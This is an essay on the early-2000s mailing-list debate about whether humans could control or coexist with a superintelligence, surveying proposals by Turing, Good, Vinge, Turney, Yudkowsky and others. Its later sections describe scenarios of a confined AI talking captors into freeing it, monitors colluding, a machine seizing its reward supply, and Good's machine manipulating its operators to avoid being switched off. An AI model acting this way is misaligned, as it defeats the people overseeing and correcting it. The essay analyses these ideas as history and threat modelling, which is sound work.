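# Could humans control or live alongside a more intelligent and powerful species? The early-2000s online debate about AI

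## The question, and where people argued about it

Around 2000, people on a handful of internet mailing lists argued about what would happen to humans if someone built a machine far more intelligent than they are. They asked whether people could make such a machine do what they wanted and, if not, whether people could live alongside it. AI alignment, the research field that now works on the first question, did not yet exist. Programmers, students, science-fiction writers and a few academics did most of the arguing.

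They called the machine a superintelligence (SI), meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. None existed to study, so people reasoned from evolution, the history of software and analogy. Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all regulars of the old lists, were still debating AI futures online in January 2026. Mindplex's reviewer recognised the issues from twenty-five years before (*An extropian festival*, 2026).

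### Four claims that the posts run together

People who said that humans would or would not be all right often had different things in mind. At least four claims were in play:

- Control by design. The builders give the machine goals that make it behave well, and it keeps those goals as it grows.
- Control by confinement. The builders cut the machine off from the world except for a narrow channel, and people decide what to do with whatever comes out.
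- Control by force. People stop dangerous projects, through law, police or sabotage, before any machine is too powerful to stop.
- Coexistence without control. Nobody can make the machine do anything, and humans still survive with a life worth having, because it leaves them room.

Each rests on different facts, so an argument against one may not count against the others. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl, a persistent critic of plans to build a superintelligence, asked in his post *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000) how anyone could predict the growth of an AI's core across many orders of magnitude and guarantee that it would still obey its constraints. His question is about control by design, and doesn't address whether a machine that had escaped its constraints would harm anyone. Leitl had a separate argument for that, which Yudkowsky (2001) quoted in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. He said that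 he did not care what the AIs wanted, so long as they were big, fast, powerful, growing exponentially and had agendas of their own. A reader could accept the first argument and reject the second, expecting a machine that nobody can steer and that has no interest in helping or harming people.

In this report, humans control a superintelligence if they can decide what it does or stop it, even against its own inclination. Yudkowsky used the word more loosely. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he wrote that "maintaining control" "consists of using the tool with the highest probability of working", since nobody has complete command of their own neurons or surroundings anyway. He was defending the Sysop, a hypothetical benevolent superintelligence that would run the physical environment and prevent harm in it. Humans who built a Sysop would have kept control by his definition, but by the stricter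 one they would have used it once, when they chose the goals, and then given it up. Control by design therefore has no sharp boundary with coexistence. They differ in whether the machine behaves well because of its builders' choice or because of something that any sufficiently intelligent mind would have.

Some also doubted that anyone could argue for any of the four. Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the list's steadiest contributors, discussed this in a September 1998 post on whether posthumans are understandable. If posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, he wrote, then analysis is hopeless, since insects understand nothing of human society. He called the analogy attractive, then reconsidered it. If it held completely, it would rule out confident forecasts of extinction as well as kindness, because both depend on claims about the posthuman mind.

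### Seed AI, and why speed matters

Most participants imagined engineers building a seed AI rather than building a superintelligence directly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a program "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence", which would then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again, and so on past the human level. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one and set off an "explosion".

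If each improvement to the machine makes the next one easier to find, there might be an intelligence explosion, with ability climbing from roughly human to far superhuman before people could respond. This is called a hard takeoff. If improvements get harder to find as fast as the machine gets cleverer, the climb could take decades.

In an October 2000 thread that survives in Leitl's reply, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000), Finney argued that AI would advance slowly. He thought superhuman AI could easily take more than twenty years, because nanotechnology might be late, computer speeds might level off, software had never improved very fast, and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. He also argued that self-improvement could not take off until humans had built something superhuman by their own efforts. People of ordinary intelligence had not managed to work out AI, so a machine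 at that level would be no better at improving itself. Long before self-improvement took off, he expected companies to be selling intelligent machines and the public to be arguing about them.

Leitl answered that great intelligence is not needed to create intelligence, because evolution "is dirt stupid, yet it came up with us". That is a fair reply to the claim that an unintelligent designer must fail, but it gives less support to a hard takeoff, since evolution was also extremely slow. Leitl granted that below a certain threshold of hardware, even optimal software would not get past the human scale. Brian Atkins, speaking for Yudkowsky's side, said that if Finney's reasons held, Leitl had nothing to worry about. He then asked what Leitl would do if they turned out to be wrong, rather than disputing them one by one.

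How we judge all four claims depends on who was right about how fast AI would improve. If it takes decades, builders can try a design on a weak machine, see where its goals go wrong and fix the next version. Guards have time to notice that a confined system has begun to outwit them. Governments can find out who is building what, and several machines of similar strength may develop together and hold one another in check. After a hard takeoff, none of this is possible. The first design has to be right, because by the time a fault shows, nobody can correct the machine. Force is useful only beforehand, against a project that still looks harmless. Coexistence may depend on the character of a single mind. According to a summary by Yudkowsky, which appears in Atkins's post to the same thread (2000), Leitl had said that rapid self-enhancement means one mind wins everything even if several AIs start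 out together.

Yudkowsky thought that people who could not settle how quickly an AI would gain intelligence should design for a very rapid rise. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, expected a Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are benevolent by design) to gain intelligence slowly and to work within a human economy. In an October 2000 post on "friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was likelier or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario". This is good advice for design, because a goal system that survives a fast rise should survive a slow one, and being wrong wastes only some engineering work. The same reasoning does not justify force, because policing programmers in case of a fast rise would do real harm without any benefit if the rise turned out to be slow.

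### What AI could do in 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute

Existing programs provided little evidence. In his plan, Yudkowsky called Eurisko, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI "or, for that matter, of any AI". He considered a program promising if it had done at least one thing no human had done, and he said Eurisko had done so in fields from game-playing to chip design. Other programmers could not build on Lenat's source code because it was not available. Leitl, who thought even less of the field, saw traces of robust, general intelligence only in university laboratories for artificial life, where researchers bred programs by simulated evolution. He called that work "absolutely innocuous" and decades from the market. When Atkins pointed to television commercials for "intelligent" software, Leitl replied that this was what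 marketing people understood by intelligence. He saw no reason to regulate AI research until something came close to being dangerous.

Nobody in the debate thought an existing system needed controlling, but participants disagreed about how much warning they would get. Yudkowsky set 2010 as his target for the seed AI and preferred 2005. He offered these dates as a deadline and said they were not the most likely ones. He set the deadline because he believed that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would soon make possible wars that could kill everyone, and that a superintelligence was the best chance of preventing them.

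*The Plan to Singularity* proposed a nonprofit organisation to bring about the Singularity. It would let people work on the problem full time, rent the supercomputers for the last stage, and take tax-deductible donations, which Yudkowsky hoped would come chiefly from Silicon Valley millionaires. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. By then the plan had changed. Yudkowsky had first wanted an open-source project with a whole industry around it, because he thought no single team could afford to build a mind. In a note added after the founding, he replaced this with a private research team, explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might make the work cheaper than he had thought. The best-known organisation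 in the debate thus began as an attempt to build a superintelligence, by people who thought delay was the greater danger.

### The lists, the magazine and the regulars

The Extropians list was the main venue. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, credits a member named Perry with starting it in 1991. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, which More had co-founded to promote life extension, the expansion of human powers and, in its early years, a society with little government. In September 1998 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the list's discussion of his idea of a technological "singularity", and the economist Robin Hanson, Finney and others (1998) debated it with him. In a November 2000 post opposing new entry checks, Yudkowsky still valued the list as a "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists".

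The SL4 mailing list was narrower in focus than Extropians. Its first email dates from 6 February 2000, and its name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's ranking of ideas by how far they exceed what a newcomer can calmly discuss. One member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 was an offshoot of Extropians where AI was the main subject. In a February 2002 announcement, Yudkowsky described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators who steered people away from rehashing the basics. People also forwarded posts between the two lists. In *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Atkins (2000) forwarded a message by Goertzel from SL4 to Extropians to alarm Leitl, and added that the Singularity Institute should be the least of Leitl's worries because it had no plans to evolve its programs.

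A wider public read about these ideas on KurzweilAI.net and in *Wired* magazine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil ran the website, which published essays for general readers. *Wired* profiled the Extropians in 1994, and according to The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species*, hardly anyone outside "this tiny clique" had heard of them before then. Yudkowsky's plan listed the magazine's readers among the people to win over. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that the research should be halted.

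Seven people recur in the exchanges:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, wanted a superintelligence soon and thought that good design could make it safe.
- Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, doubted that any design would hold and was prepared to see some research policed.
- Brian Atkins answered Leitl on the Singularity Institute's behalf. (Samantha Atkins, who also appears in the threads, is a different person.)
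- Hal Finney expected a slow rise that the public would see coming.
- Molloy argued with Leitl about worlds containing several AIs.
- Anders Sandberg founded the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph.
- Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, proposed to train machines into good behaviour, and was still defending the idea against Yudkowsky in a June 2006 message that he copied to four lists.

### Who was missing

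In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), the sociologist James Hughes, a critic from the political left, gives figures from a poll of Extropians taken in February and March 2002. More than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. Fifty-six percent chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Hughes's endnotes add that 18% placed themselves on the American liberal-to-left side and 5% among conservatives or moderates. They also show that 30% earned less than $10,000 a year and 24% earned $100,000 or more. On average, respondents expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017.

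List members disputed this account. Vita-More (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, objected to the description of the movement as an outgrowth of white, male, affluent American internet culture and pointed to its international roots. Hughes had also written that Extropians dismissed catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in the same thread that he had been the most worried participant in the list's debate about defences against grey goo, the hypothetical disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. He added that people working towards a superintelligence were a separate group from the Extropians. Yudkowsky has the stronger case on risk, since Leitl's posts alone show that the list did not ignore danger. Hughes's description of the movement's politics is harder to dispute, and Yudkowsky's own email signature in a post of June 1999 included the line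 "Voting for Libertarians".

Those politics affected which answers got a sympathetic hearing. In his plan, Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation. When Finney suggested that governments might send "Turing Police" after AI researchers, Atkins asked whether officials would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. It was a reasonable practical question, but few people on the list were interested in answering it.

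In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a more restricted mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about a superintelligence as fast as possible. He approved each subscriber himself. The charter in his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), barred discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle" and nearly all philosophy, ethics and morality, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss these back to the Extropians list.

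### What survives

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in July 1996, when More (1996) reposted *The Extropian Principles* to mark the move to a new server. Before that, the list was open only to paying members, who were not allowed to forward posts, and nobody archived its early days. When Yudkowsky learned this in 1999, he half-jokingly compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Some material still got out, including a 1994 statistics report that survives on another list because a member forwarded it there. The report shows 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet spell.

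The surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to the LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The successor list's archive starts about a year and a half after the old one ends. The messages are good evidence of what a person wrote on a given day and who answered, but not of what most subscribers thought, because the archive holds nothing from people who only read, and some of the discussion took place in private email or on restricted lists. Most of the web links in the posts are dead, and a linked essay that survives may differ from the version people were arguing about. The copy of *The Plan to Singularity* quoted here, for example, dates from April 2001 and opens with Yudkowsky's warning that much of it is obsolete.

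## Ways of controlling a superior machine proposed before 2000

Most of the arguments on the lists came from earlier work. By 1998, mathematicians, AI researchers and science-fiction writers had proposed nearly every method of control that list members would later debate, and had usually given a reason to doubt it.

### Turing, Good and Vinge

The mathematician Alan Turing spoke about thinking machines on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, and questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, said that once machines could think, they would soon leave human abilities far behind, and that sooner or later "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing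 offered no remedy, though he did mention Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler had proposed a remedy in an 1863 essay, quoted by Muehlhauser in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which called for "war to the death" against every machine.

I. J. Good, whose 1959 idea of an "explosion" was the source of the lists' picture of a hard takeoff, returned to it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because such a machine could design its own successors, the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

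Good thus expected the machine itself to supply the method of control. This seems partly circular, because people already have a good deal of control over a machine that answers honestly, and a dishonest answer would be worthless or even harmful, since the machine could recommend a safeguard that it knows how to defeat. However, a machine only slightly cleverer than its builders, which they can still check and switch off, might give sound advice about its successor. Good's proviso then requires the early machines to stay docile for long enough and people to have time to act on what they learn, though a hard takeoff would leave them very little.

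He also wrote, in 1959, that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1982 he observed that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This suggestion has the same difficulty as the proviso, since whoever asks has to trust the machine's answer.

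Vernor Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that Good had outlined the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than "humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

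The comparison with rabbits and humans is hard to fault as an observation about nature, because no species controls a much cleverer one. But rabbits did not make humans or choose what humans want, whereas the builders of a machine choose at least its starting goals. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against trying to confine or threaten a finished machine, but a much weaker one against trying to design a machine that behaves well. Vinge seems to have recognized that the comparison would not settle everything, because he argued separately against confinement and against built-in rules.

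Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, thought people could restrict a superhuman device with rules or confine it physically, and then safely examine what it produced. In reply, Vernor Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time. Vinge called this kind of mind, which is human-like but faster, weakly superhuman. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach a human insight in a thousand years, however fast it ran.

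The thought experiment shows that a confined mind could have an enormous advantage in thinking time, but not that it would want to leave. Vinge assumes it would because a human prisoner would. In 1998, list members discussed the practical details of containment.

He argued that competition would defeat built-in rules. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, and competitors would choose the more able and more dangerous kind. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason, since every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Cade, a writer whom Muehlhauser quotes, had described a version of this dilemma in 1966. If a government limits the data it gives a superhuman machine, it gets worse advice, but if it sets no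 limit, it has in effect handed the country over to the machine.

These are claims about people, and they would hold even if the rules worked perfectly on every machine that had them. Their strength depends on how much less capable a machine becomes when it is made safe, which Vinge did not estimate. A few governments or companies might well agree to accept a loss of one per cent, but if a safe machine is only half as capable, Vinge is probably right.

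### Turney's eight methods

Two years before Vinge's paper, Peter Turney's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) went through the options more carefully. It listed eight ways to control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human being, which he called a SIM. Turney was a machine learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council and had a doctorate in philosophy. He wrote the piece for the periodical of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association and took many of his examples from novels. He thought that even people who welcomed the machines as humanity's successors had a reason to want some control, because humanity, as the "stepping stone", "should not be trampled by careless feet".

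The simplest method is to give the machine goals that agree with ours. Turney assumed that an intelligent machine would have goals, perhaps knowledge, survival or power. He doubted the method because a SIM might be too complex for anyone to understand well enough to design its goals. He also pointed out that people might approve of a goal but hate how the machine pursued it, as happens in Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The machines in the story exist to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist.

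Turney considered making the machine weak-willed, or as eager to please its owner as a good dog. He suspected that superintelligence is incompatible with subservience, but gave no argument for this and left it for research. The incompatibility isn't obvious. Clever people often resent taking orders, but that may have more to do with being primates with rivals than with intelligence. His worry about complexity is stronger, particularly for a seed AI, because each version rewrites the last and the builders understand only the first.

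Turing had suggested that an AI should feel pleasure and pain in order to learn, and Turney saw that whoever supplied them could steer the machine. He followed the psychologist B. F. Skinner in holding that reward is more efficient than punishment. If a machine has 100 options and its owner wants it to take one, the owner can reward that one or punish the other 99. But a machine manipulated with pleasure might come to resent people, as an addict resents a dealer, and a dealer whose customer is much cleverer "is in a precarious position".

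The objection still applies if the machine feels no resentment, or anything else, toward its owner and simply wants the reward. It can get the reward either by obeying or by seizing the supply. It will work for its owner while it can't reach the supply, but once it can, the owner has nothing left to offer it.

Turney also considered programming machines with particular emotions. He suggested that humans might escape slavery if the machines loved them, noting that "free" originally meant "dear" or "beloved" and described the children of a household as opposed to its slaves. But he objected that people have done many unpleasant things in the name of love. Fear seemed worse to him, because a machine that feared people might decide to eliminate them. He concluded that control through emotion has too many unpredictable side effects.

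Turney took his account of ethics from James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, in which the essence of ethics is empathy, the ability to imagine oneself in another's position. On this view, a machine that empathised with humans should not be dangerous to them. Turney had practical doubts, because the Golden Rule is hard to follow and empathy would be hard to program. A more serious problem is that torturers and confidence tricksters are often good at imagining how other people feel, so the machine would also have to care about humans. And a machine that treated others exactly as it wished to be treated might give humans things that only a machine would want.

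Good had proposed a rule for this situation, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party gains.

### Laws, limits and fusion

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics were the best-known proposal, though he had devised them for stories. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. Turney answered by citing the satirist John Sladek, who had described eleven ways a robot could misread the laws. Before it can obey the first law, a machine has to decide what a human being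 is. It might conclude that it is human itself and stop taking orders from other humans, or that most people aren't human.

The ranking of the laws is a problem even if the machine gets every definition right. The first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm, and it outranks obedience. A robot that foresees harm in smoking, driving or voting must therefore step in and ignore any order to stop, which is roughly what Williamson's machines do. If obedience came first, people's safety would depend on who gave the orders.

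Turney knew of one program that obeyed a version of the first law. In 1990 Steven Vere and Timothy Bickmore had described Homer, a rudimentary agent in command of a simulated robot submarine. Homer could take photographs, refuel, pick things up and shoot. It would shoot a mine or a shark but not a person, and its builders had included the gun mainly to test the first law without alarming politicians and the press. Turney assumed that nobody would release Homer into the real world without good evidence that it obeyed the law. But Homer's perception was symbolic as well as simulated, so the program presumably received "person" as a ready-made label. If so, its obedience in the simulation would not help answer Sladek's question of how a machine decides who counts as a person.

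Another approach is to limit the machine's intelligence or knowledge. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the law limits how intelligent an AI may be, and "Turing Police" enforce it. In Gregory Benford's story "Me/Days", the law requires people to erase a SIM's memory after each job, so that it never learns enough to be dangerous. Turney also suggested legal limits on self-awareness, and passed on a friend's proposal that people organise the machines into committees, on the grounds that a committee is much less intelligent than any of its members. He worried that an AI approaching a legal limit would naturally try to evade it, as happens in both stories.

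An AI would try to evade a limit on its growth only if growth served its goals. That is probably true of many goals, but it is an assumption. While the limit holds, the people enforcing it face a machine no cleverer than they are, so their odds are better than in most of Turney's other cases. As Vinge's argument about competition suggests, people who want a stronger machine than the law allows are more likely than the AI to break the rule.

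Turney's most drastic method was to link the machine so closely to a human brain that the two became one entity, and asking which controlled the other made no sense. He remarked that most people would probably consider the result inhuman, and might count this as a disadvantage. Vinge was more hopeful about a gradual version, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought building on human minds would be easier than designing a mind from scratch, and proposed modest first steps such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Fusion removes the question of control for the person inside the link, but everyone else still has to live with a superintelligence that began as a person with ambitions and grudges.

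### Who monitors the monitor

People could also control a SIM by killing it, or threatening to, if it disobeyed. Turney called this brute force. He objected that people would have to watch the machine continually to notice disobedience. A SIM could outsmart a human supervisor or a simple program, so the supervisor would have to be another SIM. People would then have to trust the second machine, which Turney compared to "trusting a pack of wolves to keep each other from attacking sheep". Using a third machine to watch the second would raise the same problem.

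Noticing the offence may not be enough either. Turney expected a disobedient SIM to defend itself by copying its software into several other machines. He suggested some counters:

- a virus that seeks out and destroys every copy
- hardware or software that discourages copying
- a self-destruct mechanism that goes off unless someone regularly sends the machine a special code
- tight restrictions on the machine's access to other hardware

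The self-destruct code is the cleverest, because the machine destroys itself if people do nothing. It still requires monitoring, since someone has to know when to withhold the code. It also gives the machine a strong reason to win over whoever sends it. In 1970, Good described how a machine might do this. People thought they could always switch off the power, he wrote, but the machine could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, and select older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

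The regress would be fatal if every monitor had to be as clever as the machine it watched. The argument depends on the claim that a machine can outwit a less intelligent monitor, and how true that is depends on the size of the gap between them. Auditors catch fraud by people cleverer than they are, and people can often check a mathematical proof they could never have found. People might therefore build a series of machines, each only a little more capable than the last. Humans would watch the least capable machine, which would watch the next, and so on. The regress would then end with people, and nobody would have to take the most capable machine on trust.

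The ladder's risks accumulate, because if one monitor fails, people can no longer rely on anything above it. If there are ten steps and each monitor independently has a 95% chance of catching a deception by the machine above it, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If each monitor is 99% reliable, it is about 90%. The machines on the lower steps also have to exist before the top one does, and people need time to test them. They would have that time in a slow rise. But if a seed AI went from below human level to far above it in a week, there would be no machines to put on the middle steps, and Turney's regress would still apply.

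His wolves raise a separate difficulty. Wolves make bad guards because they all want the same sheep, so the comparison assumes that the machines have a shared interest in deceiving people. Machines with different goals might not, and people could reward one for exposing another. But two machines that want different things can still strike a bargain at the expense of a third party, and humans might be unable to follow the negotiation. So a ladder of monitors needs small gaps, time to build it and some reason for the monitors not to collude, and the people on the lists disagreed about how likely each of these was. (Shepherds do guard sheep with the descendants of wolves, but they had thousands of generations in which to breed them.)

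### Can anyone predict a posthuman?

Each of these methods depends on a prediction about the machine. A threat works if the machine would rather survive than disobey, and a reward works if it wants something people can give. To confine a machine, people must expect that nothing it communicates will persuade or trick a guard into freeing it. Controlling something means choosing actions by their likely effects on it, and someone with no idea of those effects can only guess. If a superintelligence were wholly unpredictable, every method on Turney's list would fail.

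Some list members thought a superintelligence would be unpredictable. Dan Clemmensen wrote that it was impossible to assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might take, so long as the laws of physics allowed it. Hanson replied that this seemed clearly false if taken literally, and asked what Clemmensen meant. Another member argued in July 1998 that incomprehensibility was part of the definition of a god, and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

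Vinge had encouraged this way of talking by calling the future beyond superintelligence "unknowable", so Hanson organised a debate with him. According to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and then anyone could join the debate on the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

Vinge noted in his replies that the most common complaint this time was about unknowability, whereas in earlier conversations he had mostly met people who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. He retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds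 at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to take Hanson's view more seriously. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an extraordinary intuition working beneath it.

Even then, a supervisor might follow every decision at the top level of such a mind and still have no way to check the intuition behind it.

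In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the milder wording and said the real dispute was now about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years might bring superhuman machines and a world we can hardly picture. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking, and offered two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. The first is good evidence that other things matter besides processor speed, but the second is weaker because the computers of 1998 did little of the inventing.

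Finney (1998), in *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, questioned the analogy between insects and humans, then asked what an insect's model of the world gets right. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and since some humans do catch butterflies, this model is correct at its level of detail. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding anything about them. So people might predict a few things that matter to them about posthumans, while missing nearly everything else.

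Finney's argument is a fair answer to anyone who says that prediction is hopeless. It supports some hope of coexistence, because a butterfly that knows when to flee may manage to live alongside a stronger creature. But this knowledge gives the butterfly no influence over what the stronger creature does, so the argument offers no hope of control.

Hanson had replied to an earlier posting of the same piece by asking why humans treat ants so badly. He suggested that we kill them because we can't tell them what we want. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup to clear the dust from a chalked square, he argued, people would love ants and the species would have a secure future. Software is usually much dumber than ants, but programmers keep it because its general interfaces let people put it to use. Human language is general too, so posthumans could always explain a job to us. If they found humans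 useless, it would more likely be because humans couldn't do the job, or couldn't do it as cheaply as some competitor. Hanson meant this as a point about communication, but it implies that humans' future would also depend on how cheaply they could work.

Hanson was more confident that people could understand a superior machine. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, he wrote that enough people with enough time could work out just about anything important. One member on the same side of the argument expected superintelligences to be bigger and faster but still understandable. He compared humans to an old 8086 processor trying to break the codes of a far later chip that changed them every day. The old processor would break them eventually, but its answers might be out of date by then. That delay is a problem for supervision, because a supervisor has to understand a plan before the machine has carried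 it out.

People can sometimes predict a result without predicting any of the steps. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the next move but can confidently predict who will win, because the beginner knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. Monitoring a machine requires some knowledge of its steps, while design by goals mainly requires knowing what the machine is trying to do. Design by goals could therefore work even if the machine were too intelligent for anyone to supervise, as long as the builders had got the goals right and the machine kept them.

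Yudkowsky, then eighteen or nineteen, was also thinking about aims. In his reply to Finney of 8 September 1998, Yudkowsky reduced the matter to three questions. Does a superintelligence still care about efficiency, and so need atoms? Does it consider humans valuable? If it does, would it upgrade them by force? He then read off the outcomes:

- If it needs atoms and does not value humans, we are dead.
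- If it needs atoms and values humans, we become posthumans or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient.
- If it values humans and would upgrade them by force, we become posthumans.
- If it values humans and would not force them, we live on in a simulated world until we grow up.
- If it neither needs atoms nor values humans, it probably gives us all the computing capacity we want, or else leaves us alone.

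None of the three addresses what people could make the machine do. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and that they changed from month to month.

Vinge thought the machines might want something else. The physicist Michael Nielsen had compared humans with bacteria, which nobody really dominates, and Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might share a planet in the same way. The superhumans might even prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star. He mentioned a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition rules everywhere else. Vinge worried that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with humans.

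## Whether a superior species would displace humans: Bill Joy and his critics, 2000

In April 2000 Bill Joy took the argument to a much larger public with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He told readers of *Wired* that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct, and that people should give up the most dangerous of this work. Members of the Extropians list had heard most of this before. But Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped write the Berkeley version of Unix, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of computers. In July Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his worries on CNN and at several forums of the Aspen Institute. In November the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people, which led Kilty to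 read the essay and reply in *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000).

### What Joy claimed about robots

Joy grouped the three technologies together because robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". The dangers are otherwise different. He feared that genetics could produce a plague, released by accident or on purpose, and that nanotechnology could produce grey goo. Neither needs intelligence to kill everyone, and Joy thought a small group with the right knowledge could make either. A robot would be dangerous because it was capable, and companies would build it openly because it was useful. So evidence about plagues is of little help in judging whether robots would displace people, though Joy moves freely between the two dangers in his essay.

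Joy based his forecast for robots on faster computers. He had expected computers to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. He concluded that by 2030 people could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

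Kilty answered that Joy had "not the tiniest shred of an argument" for either the robot or the species. The criticism is fair about the robot, because a fast computer is no use to someone who doesn't know what program to run on it, but it is less fair about the species. People build robots, so a machine that could do everything people do could build them too, if it had a factory.

Joy also argued from his own career. He had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and thought that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. Kilty replied with a joke, predicting that in 2030 a robot somewhere would record that its program had "performed an illegal operation" and shut down. He had a point, since badly engineered robots might not work, and then they wouldn't displace anyone. For Joy's fear to come true, robots would have to be good at getting things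 done but bad at respecting what people want. This is quite possible, since a buyer sees at once whether a robot does its job but may learn only much later how it behaves when nobody can stop it.

### Drifting into dependence

The passage that first troubled Joy appeared in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Readers learned only when they turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. In the passage, Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases.

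In one scenario, people hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines get better results, until society is too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, only a small elite controls the machines. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work, so it can exterminate the rest of humanity, let it dwindle, or look after it like domestic animals.

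The first case needs neither a hostile machine nor a hard takeoff. The second case matters even more to the debate about control, because humans control the machines completely and most people still lose everything. Control doesn't guarantee coexistence unless the people who have it are willing to share the benefits.

Kilty replied that humans had depended on crops and animals for thousands of years without worrying about it, and that the Earth couldn't support its present population without technology. But crops don't make decisions, so the comparison doesn't show that depending on a machine's judgement is safe. He also noted that the economy of 2000 was short of workers, but Kaczynski was describing a world in which machines do all the work. Kilty's better answer was that politicians would insist on belonging to any elite, and politicians need votes. This would protect ordinary people as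 long as elections still decided who had power.

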